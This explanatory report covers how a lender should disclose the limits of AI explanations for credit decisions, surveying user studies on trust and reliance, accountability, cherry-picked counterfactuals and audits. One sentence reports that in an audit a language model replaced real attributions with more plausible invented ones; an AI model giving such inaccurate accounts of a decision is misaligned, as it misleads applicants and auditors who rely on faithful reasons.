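### What a lender may withhold

There are good reasons to withhold some details. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) warn in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* that explanations can help attackers copy a model or recover its training data. Sokol and Flach add that some explanations consist of training data, such as those that justify a decision by citing similar past customers.

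To protect privacy, the lender should not show one customer's record to another. It can instead describe its reference data by size, dates and averages, as the technical sheet does. Even averages can reveal personal information if the group is small. For example, if two people know their average income, each can work out what the other earns.

**Trade secrets.** How much an explanation gives away depends on the model. The completed LIME sheet lists LIME's coefficients as leaking no information, which is too optimistic. If the lender ran LIME on its original formula without grouping the numbers into bands, the coefficients would be 1 for income and −2 for debt, which is nearly the whole model. Sokol and Flach suggest replacing exact thresholds with phrases like "slightly more". That protects the lender but hurts the applicant, since someone deciding whether to pay off 7,000 needs the exact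 number. Limiting how many invented applications a person can test online is fairer.

**Gaming.** IAIS accepts that insurers may be unable to tell customers in detail how they detect fraud. This is reasonable, because people could use a list of warning signs to avoid detection. In ordinary credit decisions, by contrast, an applicant who pays off debt in response to the lender's letter is doing what the lender wants. If applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the lender's model has a problem, and secrecy only delays its discovery.

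Trade secrecy, privacy and the risk of cheating can justify withholding weights, thresholds, customer records and fraud signals, but they rarely justify withholding the limitations of an explanation. The sentence "We can't say which of these two reasons mattered more" contains no trade secret and identifies nobody, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to cheat. A lender that leaves out such a sentence on grounds of confidentiality should have to explain what the sentence would give away.

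When the lender withholds information, it should say what kind, for example, "We have not listed the checks we use to detect fraud." It should still give the full record to its validators and auditors, and to any authority entitled to see it.

### When a warning is not enough

An explanation is worth keeping only if people can still use it safely after reading the warning about its limitations. If the warning is "Ignore the order of these reasons," they can still use the reasons themselves. But an explanation isn't worth keeping if it needs the warning "One of these reasons may be false, and we don't know which," because readers can't safely rely on any of them.

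In a hypothetical case, the lender sends 10,000 refusal letters a year and finds that 4% name an input that had no effect on the score. It can hold back those 400 letters if it can identify them. Otherwise, a warning on every letter would leave 400 people with a false reason and give the other 9,600 cause to doubt a true one. Lago and colleagues leave thresholds to each application, so the lender has to set its own. Converting percentages into numbers of people makes it harder to set one that is too lenient.

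If an explanation fails, the lender should take these steps in order and stop at the first one that solves the problem:

1. Remove the part that failed, such as the order or the numbers, and test what is left.
2. Withdraw explanations for the affected cases, if it can recognise them in advance.
3. Withdraw the method altogether and test another from the beginning.
4. Replace the model with one that people can read.

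The lender goes straight to the third step if the explanations barely change when it replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, or if they miss an obvious planted shortcut. In either case, no part of the explanations is reliable enough to keep.

Readers can draw an unsound conclusion from a sound attribution. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives an example from heart disease data. Among similar patients, the SHAP values for age rose with age. But increasing only the age of one of those patients lowered that patient's predicted risk, because the attributions for other inputs also changed. The paper's proposed card for doctors varies the age of each nearby patient and draws lines around the largest and smallest changes in prediction. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of a different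 age.

The paper also proves a limit on how wrong this kind of reading can be on average:

average squared error ≤ d² × ε

Here d is the number of inputs, and ε is the largest variance in any one input's attribution among similar cases with the same value for that input. The error is the one made by treating the model's output as a simple sum of separate effects.

With the lender's three inputs and an invented ε of 4, the average squared error is at most 9 × 4 = 36, so the typical error is at most 6 points. That is small enough to be useful to an applicant who is 14 points short. With 17 inputs, the limit on the average squared error would be 289 × 4 = 1,156, and the limit on the typical error would be 34 points, which is too high to be useful to that applicant. The actual error may be much smaller, so the lender should measure it before dropping the claim.

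Withdrawing an explanation does not remove the duty to give reasons. If a lender's attributions fail, it may still be able to use counterfactuals that it has checked on the model. If those fail too, it has to change the model. Hall and colleagues recommend highly readable models for any decision that could alter someone's life, which goes further than IAIS's suggestion that insurers consider simpler ones. A lender that has reached the fourth step has an easier choice than this general advice suggests, because it has already failed to find a usable explanation for its current model.

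### When to update the disclosure

The lender should review all three texts whenever any of these changes:

- the model, including routine retraining
- the approval cut-off
- the explanation software, its settings or its reference data
- the provider, or anything the provider supplies
- the kinds of people who apply, for example after the lender launches a new product
- the law on what applicants must receive

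It should also review them when the expiry date arrives, when a test fails, or when several complaints point to the same error. Loan officers can help because they are likely to notice if the reasons on their screens suddenly look different.

Some models make the first trigger hard to apply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, and some models update themselves as new data arrive. The lender can monitor the explanations instead. It could keep a fixed set of 500 past refusals, explain them again every week, and review the disclosure if the printed reasons change for more than, say, five of them. The old cases will gradually stop resembling new ones, so the lender should also test a fresh sample from time to time.

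Each version of the disclosure needs a number and a date, and the lender should keep old versions, because an applicant who disputes a decision made in March needs the disclosure that applied then.

If the lender discovers that it has been sending out false reasons, it should write to the people who received them, tell them the correct reasons and offer to look at their applications again. Correcting only future letters would leave these people misinformed, and some of them may already be paying off the wrong debt.

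## Checking whether readers understand the disclosure

The lender's note tells loan officers to ignore the order of two reasons and to check the figures against the applicant's documents. An officer could understand every word of this and still make the same decisions as before. Another might become suspicious of the model in general and start overruling it when it is right. A test of the note therefore has to measure three outcomes separately:

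- *understanding*: whether readers know what the warning means
- *trust*: whether their opinion of the model or the explanation changes
- *calibrated reliance*: whether they rely on the system as much as its performance warrants, which in practice means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong

The disclosure note is only worth having if it makes readers' reliance better calibrated. Trust is easier to measure, because a questionnaire is enough, but a fall in trust can be good or bad.

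### What readers miss without a warning

People often read more into an accurate explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an experiment that predates the current generation of AI tools, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for simple models of disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". They could check one statement against the explanation, but the other went beyond it, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer".

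One explanation was a bar chart of how much each measurement mattered to the model overall. Many participants wrongly thought it also showed whether a higher value raised or lowered a person's risk. With this chart, 68% correctly judged the statement that could be checked against the explanation, compared with 53% with counterfactuals. Participants did best with counterfactuals on statements that went beyond what the explanation showed, but only 39% of those answers were correct. The chart was easier to understand than counterfactuals but also easier to over-read, and people who over-read it were more confident than those who noticed that it didn't show the direction of the effect.

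Participants with a background in science or technology did better on the checkable statements but not significantly better on the others. Few of them knew much about machine learning, so this is only weak evidence about data scientists. It is still a reason for the lender to test its validators as well as its loan officers.

People are also bad at noticing that an explanation is wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. A heatmap highlighted the part of each line that supposedly determined the AI's answer. The researchers shifted the highlighting so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place, and each participant saw only one level.

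| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of predictions that were right (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

When people saw the worst heatmaps, their predictions were little better than guesses, but 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% for perfect heatmaps. Asking readers whether they understand an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out if they do. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The task was deliberately abstract, so an experienced loan officer might notice more.

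### An experiment with a real warning

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning helps. They recruited 418 UK adults, representative of the population by sex, age and region, and showed each of them 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI model's melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a bonus.

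Before starting, each person saw one of five introductions:

1. no example predictions
2. two examples where the model was confident
3. two examples where it was unsure
4. one example of each
5. one example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change both the prediction and the explanation, even though the lesion is the same

The researchers conclude that only the introduction with the demonstration reliably affected how well people's case-by-case judgements matched the model's performance. The effect was small. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variance in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, compared with about 31% for the set of 15 cases a person happened to see.

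The warning also seems to have raised trust. People who saw the demonstration gave the predictions an average trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. Their accuracy estimates were also about six points higher. This may be because a system looks more honest when its makers admit its faults, but the experiment did not test this. Higher trust could be an improvement if people had trusted the model too little. Ventura and colleagues count the result as partial support for their prediction that the warning would improve calibration, but the paper's main text does not give the direction of the calibration effect.

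A bigger problem with crediting the warning is that the warned group saw both the examples and the demonstration, while the group that saw no examples saw neither. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration. Their average trust was about 71, and the two-point difference from the warned group was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not show that the demonstration itself affected trust.

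It also cannot isolate the effect of disclosing an explanation's limitations, because the demonstration showed the prediction and the explanation changing together. A participant who became more careful might have been worried only about the prediction. The researchers did not ask participants to rate the explanation separately, a common omission. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020), a review of studies from 2015 to 2019, found that only three of the 17 studies that included explanations measured trust in the explanation itself.

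Finally, the experiment measured trust rather than reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to see a doctor or overrule the model. Their ratings of trust and trustworthiness were closely correlated (0.93), which suggests that they did not distinguish between the two. There was also no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, so the lender can't assume that officers will learn the model's limits from using it briefly.

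### When trust and behaviour diverge

Lower trust does not always lead to more careful decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows how well evidence supports the claims in a language model's answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it and their confidence did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Several participants also edited little because they were short of time, as a loan officer with a queue of applications might be.

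In an older experiment with a more worrying result, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label tweets as offensive or not, then showed them the same tweets with a classifier's labels. Some people saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier, some saw highlights on random words, and some saw no highlights.

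When the classifier was 97% accurate, both kinds of highlighting lowered reported trust from 3.0 to 2.7 on a five-point scale. But people shown faithful highlighting followed the classifier's errors more often, changing a right answer to match its mistake in 36% of possible cases, compared with 6% for people shown no highlighting. These percentages are based on little data because the classifier made very few errors, and the researchers call the measure ambiguous.

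Random highlighting reduced trust in a classifier that was 76% accurate from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlighting did not. So people can sometimes sense that an explanation is meaningless, at least when they can read the tweet themselves. A loan officer given a plausible but false reason has less information to check it against.

The lender also should not rely on people's own reports of whether a warning affected them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read advice with disclaimers and rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5 on average. Yet their average trust in the advice was 3.94, and trust was generally high regardless of the disclaimer.

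### Explanations that persuade

The explanation can weaken the warning's effect because it is often persuasive. Palod and colleagues measured how persuasive language models' explanations are. They gave people who had finished high school eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

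There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a justification written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as:

false-trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust rate | Judgements that were correct |
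|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

People showed the least false trust when they saw arguments for and against an answer, accepting the fewest wrong answers. This is promising for disclosure, since the argument against an answer is a kind of warning about that case. But they accepted about seven fewer of every hundred wrong answers than the answer-only group, and the researchers report no significance tests for this difference. The chain of thought led to just as many correct judgements overall as the arguments for and against.

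The paper's abstract is harsher on the other explanations than these figures justify. It describes both chains of thought and justifications as making people accept answers whether or not they are right. Justifications did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but chains of thought left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. People who saw no explanation had the highest false-trust rate, and Palod and colleagues attribute this to those people having nothing to judge the answer by.

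Participants were poor judges of the explanations' value. They rated the justifications as helpful most often (83%) and the chains of thought least often (56.5%). They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found the chain of thought helpful, compared with 66.7% when they did not.

Other recent experiments support the general worry about persuasion. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while showing sources or inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice they overruled (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). The study's combined measure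 of appropriate reliance therefore improved, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. A lender should likewise report the two shares separately.

### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning gives an officer no way to tell which explanations to doubt. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested a more specific disclosure by showing people a quality score next to each explanation from a model that answers questions about images. On one dataset, the best version of the score raised people's accuracy by 11.1% and cut over-reliance by 15.4%. It also slightly reduced under-reliance, so people had not simply become more suspicious. The real scores worked better than random numbers presented the same way, which is good evidence that the information itself helped.

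More information does not always improve decisions, though. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. The quality scores may have worked better because they were about the explanations, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

The lender can also ask officers to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that this reduced how often people relied too much on AI. Committing first does not always prevent overreliance, though. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer and then saw the AI's suggestion. When the first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people without AI experience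 who read a text explanation switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time.

Having loan officers record their own decision before seeing the model's output is useful in a test, even if the lender does not adopt the practice for everyday work. It shows what an officer would have done alone, so the lender can distinguish an officer who went wrong by following the model from one who was already wrong.

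### How to test a disclosure

The lender can test its officers' note in six steps:

1. **Decide what would count as success.** For example, officers with the warning have to overrule more wrong recommendations without overruling noticeably more right ones.
2. **Divide the officers at random.** One group sees the explanation with the warning and the other sees it without. If there are enough officers, a third group can see "AI can make mistakes", which shows whether the specific wording adds anything. All groups should work through the same files, since the choice of cases mattered so much in the skin-lesion experiment.
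3. **Prepare practice files with known answers.** In some, the recorded debt is 12,000 but the bank statement shows 5,000, so the refusal is wrong and a careful officer can find out why. Past refusals are less useful, because the lender never learned whether those applicants would have repaid.
4. **Make some of the explanations false.** A note might give "time at address" as the main reason when changing it hardly moves the score. The lender should include false explanations with both right and wrong recommendations, and count how often officers report true explanations as false. These files must never reach a real applicant.
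5. **Record decisions before asking for opinions.** Officers decide alone, see the recommendation and decide again. Only then do they rate their trust in the model and, separately, in the explanation.
6. **Ask comprehension questions last.** If they come earlier, they can teach officers what to look for.

Refusal letters need a slightly different test, with people who resemble the lender's applicants. Xuan and colleagues found that people with less education understood explanations less well, so a sample of graduates would make the letter look clearer than it is. Their three-answer format suits the sample letter well:

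| Statement | Right answer |
|---|---|
| "Borrowing 7,000 from a relative to pay off my debt would meet the lender's conditions." | False |
| "The lender refused me partly because of my debt." | True |
| "My income counted against me more than my debt did." | Cannot tell |
| "I would have failed to repay this loan." | Cannot tell |

The mixture of answers matters because otherwise someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would look very careful. The lender should also ask readers to choose a plan, and one option could be to move somewhere cheaper, which would break the letter's condition about moving home. A reader who picks that plan has misunderstood something that could lose them the loan, even if they say the letter was perfectly clear.

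### When trust falls but decisions do not improve

Suppose the lender tests its note on 40 officers, 20 with the warning and 20 without. Each officer decides on 20 files, and the model's recommendation is wrong in half of them. **All the figures in this example are invented.**

| Measure | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 45% | 85% |
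| Average trust in the model (0 to 100) | 72 | 58 |
| Right recommendations followed | 160 of 200 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Correct decisions | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The officers who saw the warning overruled 20 more wrong recommendations, but also 20 more right ones. They had become more suspicious of every recommendation without getting better at identifying the bad ones. A lender that looked only at comprehension and trust would miss this and call the warning a success.

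In everyday work the result could be worse, because the practice files contain far more errors than real ones. If the model is right 92% of the time, 1,000 real files contain 920 right recommendations and 80 wrong ones. At the rates in the table, the officers would make this many correct decisions:

- without the warning: 0.8 × 920 + 0.4 × 80 = 768
- with the warning: 0.7 × 920 + 0.5 × 80 = 684

With the warning, officers would catch eight more of the model's mistakes but also overrule 92 more correct recommendations. The lender might accept some of these extra overrides if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than an unnecessary override, but it should make that choice knowingly. The calculation assumes that officers behave the same way when errors are rare, which the lender can check with a second set of files containing fewer mistakes.

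The 400 decisions in each group come from only 20 officers, and one very cautious officer could account for many of those decisions. The lender should therefore calculate a result for each officer and compare those results, instead of treating every decision as independent.

Stronger wording would probably make this note worse, since the officers already understand it. A better approach is to help them find the files that need attention, for example by showing the recorded debt next to the figure on the bank statement and highlighting any difference. Suppose officers shown this version follow 80% of correct recommendations and overrule 60% of wrong ones. On the same 1,000 files, they would make 0.8 × 920 + 0.6 × 80 = 784 correct decisions, 16 more than with no warning and 100 more than with the original note.

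## Whether disclosure makes a provider accountable

The invented lender could write an honest disclosure, test it on readers and still never be held accountable for wrongly refusing an applicant. Whether it is held accountable depends on who receives the disclosure and what they can do in response.

### What accountability consists of

A widely used definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. As *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes it, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), which adapts the definition to applications built on language models, adds that the forum needs standards to judge by. It also holds that there is no accountability if any of these elements is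 missing.

The table applies these elements to a refused loan.

| Element | At the invented lender | Can an explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | A law or contract requires the lender to give reasons | No |
| Account of what happened | "Your debt lowered your score" | Yes, if it is faithful |
| Justification | Evidence that people with this much debt repay less often, and that the rule is fair | No |
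| Questions | The applicant asks what would have happened with other figures | It can suggest questions, but nobody has to answer them |
| Judgement | An ombudsman decides whether the refusal met the legal standard | No, though it can serve as evidence |
| Consequences | The lender reverses the refusal, pays compensation or withdraws the model | No |

An explanation therefore supplies one element of accountability and helps with two others. Disclosing its limitations makes it better evidence. In the lender's invented technical sheet, the main reason changes with the reference data for 22% of refusals. An ombudsman who had read this would know not to rely on the order of the reasons.

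An applicant can ask questions but cannot impose consequences. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), being harmed is almost always enough to give someone a place in the forum and the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds that assessments and other documents give people grounds to contest a system only if the public can make demands on both the actor and the forum. Better letters will not help applicants if the ombudsman ignores their complaints. Darapaneni and colleagues cite Edwards and Veale (2017) for a similar point, that even an accurate attribution is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object.

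### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Even the one element an explanation can supply is in doubt, because the lender usually chooses the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a lender writing to someone who might sue for discrimination would rather send one that gives no grounds for a lawsuit.

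A lender can change the reasons it gives without lying, because it chooses the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and the model, and each choice can affect those reasons. Bordt and colleagues used standard software on public datasets to show how much freedom this gives. For a common type of complex model trained on German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical applicant using one model also worked on another, so a lender could also change the explanation by changing the model.

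In their most striking example, they trained two classifiers on breast cancer data, one properly, which reached 96% accuracy, and one on random labels, which reached 36%. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. This was a visual comparison of individual cases, so it does not establish how often an examiner would be fooled. It is still a good reason not to accept a sensible-looking attribution as evidence that a model works.

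Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can submit cases to the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly. For example, the examiner could compare approval rates for men and women on data that the lender did not choose. This is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant cannot submit cases to the model and still needs reasons for the decision.

Their broader conclusion, that local post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings are "either trivial or harmful", is too strong. A lender profits from people who repay, so its interests partly match those of a creditworthy applicant. A counterfactual that the lender promises to honour is useful whatever the lender's motives, because the applicant can meet the terms and hold the lender to its promise. The conclusion is much more convincing for attributions, because they don't commit the lender to anything.

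Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability". In one of their examples, a self-driving car crashes and the manufacturer publishes explanations that point to poor roads and human error. The explanations may all be correct, but they leave out the car's delayed braking.

### How well auditors can detect cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if another one from the organisation's specification ranks above it. The specification consists of the models, the methods for generating counterfactuals and a rule for ranking the results, including how to break ties.

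In one paper's opening example, Bob refuses Alice a loan using a model based on income, gender and years worked. He tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and she gets the loan two years later. But she would also have been accepted if she had identified as male. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the gender explanation, which changes only one input.

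The definition requires knowing the rule Bob really used, but not proving his motives. He could look at all the explanations and then announce a rule that favours the one he likes. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*. In their example of the 30-year-old applicant, switching the rule from fewest changes to smallest distance is enough to hide the model's use of gender. Distance is a standard criterion, so an auditor would have no obvious reason to object.

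The researchers tested what an auditor could detect by generating counterfactuals for US census data while secretly avoiding any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The table shows the results for three levels of access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | What Hinns and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| The full stated procedure, with code and random seeds | Whether each explanation ranks first under the stated rule | With smallest distance as the stated rule, 10 cases were enough to expose the cherry-picking. With fewest changes, there was no discrepancy in 10 cases and a discrepancy in 8 of 100 |
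| Part of the procedure, for example without the seeds | Whether the explanations look typical of the procedure | In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted one |
| Only the explanations | Very little | Without any limits on the possible models, methods and ranking rules, detection is provably impossible |

A small audit can easily miss violations. If 8% of a lender's explanations break its stated rule, a random sample of 10 has a 43% chance of containing none of them (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). For a sample of 50, the chance is under 2%. But even if an audit checked every case and found no violations, it could not rule out omissions, because the auditor sees only the rule that the lender chose to state.

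The 25 in 100 figure is a problem for auditors who hope to recognise cherry-picked explanations by their poor quality. The software stops at the first change that works, so removing some inputs from the search can lead it to a simpler answer. Random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking.

People who have only the letters a lender sends them can still detect one kind of false claim. Suppose the lender says it uses a weighted sum, and applicants pool their letters. If the letters show that more income helps men but hurts women, no weighted sum of income and gender could have produced them, so the lender's claim is false.

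These experiments mainly cover one dataset and one family of methods, so the exact rates will not apply to a real lender. They also test only whether an auditor can detect the problem from the explanations. An auditor who can query Bob's model could resubmit Alice's application with her gender changed to male and discover in one try that the model uses gender. This test would not reveal inputs that stand in for gender, but it is much more effective than asking whether Bob followed his ranking rule.

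According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, attributions are no safer as evidence, because a provider can manipulate them to hide discrimination.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes one of her objections to post-hoc explanations, which is that a heatmap can give people a false sense of understanding because it shows which parts of an image mattered but not what the model did with them.

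Lima and colleagues also prefer readable models because they draw more attention to the designers' role. For example, someone at the invented lender decided that debt should count twice as much as income in the original formula, and an ombudsman can ask that person for the evidence. It is easier to blame the algorithm when the model consists of 1,650 decision trees and two neural networks.

The usual reply is that readable models make more mistakes, but how many more depends on the data. Pratama and Tseng found a large difference in credit scoring, where their logistic regression wrongly flagged 530 more good borrowers than their complex model did. Bordt and colleagues found much smaller differences. On German credit data, logistic regression was 74% accurate and a complex tree model 76%. On diabetes data, the figures were 71% for linear regression and 74% for a random forest. The German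 dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites research suggesting that banks often settle for simpler models that are accurate enough.

A lender that uses a readable model still has discretion. Several formulas may predict repayment about equally well, and the lender can pick the one whose reasons look best in a letter. It can also choose which counterfactual to send. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that has tested this in adversarial settings. The big advantage is that an outsider with the formula can work out every counterfactual the lender could have sent and check every letter.

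Lenders should use a readable model by default. A lender that wants a more complex one should have to show, on its own applicants, how many more people the complex model gets right. If that number is 530, the people the readable model would wrongly refuse also have a strong interest in the complex one. If the difference is two percentage points on a small sample, the lender has no good reason to give up a model that anyone can check.

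### Asking for a justification instead

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to demand. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them to the decision, not a description of which neurons fired in the judge's brain. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided, and a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to justify its decision by citing only the score.

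In this view, a list of SHAP values belongs to the *context of discovery*, meaning how the system reached its result. An applicant needs the *context of justification*, meaning the reasons that make the result acceptable. The paper calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction" because they comply with transparency rules on paper without helping anyone. The invented lender might justify its decision by saying, "Our lending policy limits debt to a quarter of income, because borrowers above that level default twice as often. You earn 30,000 and owe 12,000." Unlike an attribution, this gives the applicant a policy to challenge and a factual claim to dispute.

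The proposal fills a real gap, because an explanation can be faithful to an unfair rule. But a justification can be sound yet have nothing to do with how the decision was made. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of their postcode. The sentence about debt would still be true and reasonable, and the lender could send it to everyone who owes more than a quarter of their income. The paper suggests that language models could write justifications, but acknowledges that the results may only seem convincing and that the models invent facts. In Pratama and Tseng's audit, a language model replaced the real attributions with more plausible ones.

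Judges' reasons are useful partly because a higher court can reverse the decision. If nobody can reverse a lender's decision in a similar way, a justification only improves the wording of the lender's letter. The lender therefore needs to provide a faithful explanation to show which rule it applied and a justification to show that the rule is defensible. The EU Court of Justice already requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a lender cannot offer a justification in place of a faithful explanation.

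### Accepting imperfect explanations with other safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that nobody can fully explain if the banks add other safeguards. For decisions about individuals, those safeguards mainly have to give people the power to question a decision and have it changed, which an explanation cannot provide.

When an organisation explains a decision, it chooses what the explanation contains, and the information flows one way. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes that affected people have a right to submit altered versions of their own case, see whether the result changes, and use the answers as evidence in an appeal. Alice, for example, could have changed only her gender and found out what Bob was hiding. The organisation would not have to reveal how its model works.

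This is the most promising of the alternatives, because it takes the choice of explanation away from the lender. But unlimited queries would help people copy the model, so the lender would need to cap the number, and people without advice may waste their queries. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an objection by Grote and Paulo that interpreting explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which ordinary people may not have. The objection also applies to query results. An ombudsman or advice charity could run the queries for people, and would also notice patterns across applicants that no individual could see.

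*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) is stricter, arguing that explanations alone do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest a decision. It adds that if an organisation cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them at all. That is a sensible limit on the safeguards approach. An imperfect explanation is tolerable if a person with the power to reverse the decision will review the case, but without that review the applicant alone bears the consequences of the explanation's flaws.

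### When a disclosure becomes a disclaimer

A lender that discloses a limitation may be trying to inform people or to protect itself. Providers of AI tools already warn that their output may be wrong while limiting their liability. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of terms of service, quotes OpenAI's warning that output may not accurately reflect real people or facts, and Anthropic's condition that customers use its services "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". Replit, which sells coding tools, warns of errors and disclaims responsibility for resulting losses. These terms concern output in general, but a provider could easily treat explanations the same way.

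The blame then tends to fall on whoever is closest to the decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take, and the nurse who is supposed to check it gets the blame for missing the error. The paper uses Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs responsibility for the failure of a larger system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The lender's note to loan officers carries this risk because it tells them to check the figures and override the model if necessary. After a wrongful refusal, the lender could point to the note and blame the officer.

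Lima and colleagues argue that counterfactuals can lead people to blame applicants too, by making them seem to have more control over a decision than they do. An applicant who is told "You would have got the loan with less debt" can seem at fault for the refusal, even if the model was wrong. Lima and colleagues base this argument on earlier research about blame and did not test it in an experiment, so how often this happens is unknown.

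One reply is that silence is worse, because an officer who receives no warning is less likely to catch an error and may be blamed anyway. A dated disclosure is also evidence of what the lender knew, which makes it harder for the lender to claim later that a problem was unforeseeable. Martens and colleagues support legal proposals that would make developers of explanation methods disclose the risks to regulators in advance, instead of leaving users to investigate for themselves. Regulators are more likely to question a disclosure than applicants who receive it in small print.

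This reply is right as far as it goes, but the lender has more options than silence and a disclaimer. It can disclose the limitation and bear the cost of it. These two sentences describe the same limitation:

> This advice may stop working if we change our model.

> If we change our model before 31 March 2027, we will still approve your loan on these terms.

The first leaves the risk with the applicant, and the second leaves it with the lender, the only one of the two that can control it. For loan officers, the equivalent is to give them enough time to check each file and a written assurance that they will not be penalised for a reasonable override. A useful test for any disclosed limitation is to ask who bears the consequences if it causes harm, because a disclosure that always leaves them with the reader is a disclaimer.

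If the lender bought its model, the contract should pass some of this cost back to the provider. Otherwise the provider is accountable to no one, and the lender has to answer to applicants for explanations it could not test.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor who works for the lender can find problems but cannot usually impose consequences. The report should therefore also go to someone who can, such as a regulator. The auditor should check five things:

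1. **Settings fixed in advance.** The lender should file its explanation method, settings, reference data, ranking rule and random seeds with an outside body before it sends any letters. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the seeds by policy and stating how much computation the search may use, because a longer search can find different answers. Filing in advance stops the lender from choosing a rule to suit a particular applicant, but it may still have tried several rules beforehand. Standards for a whole industry would leave it less room to do so.

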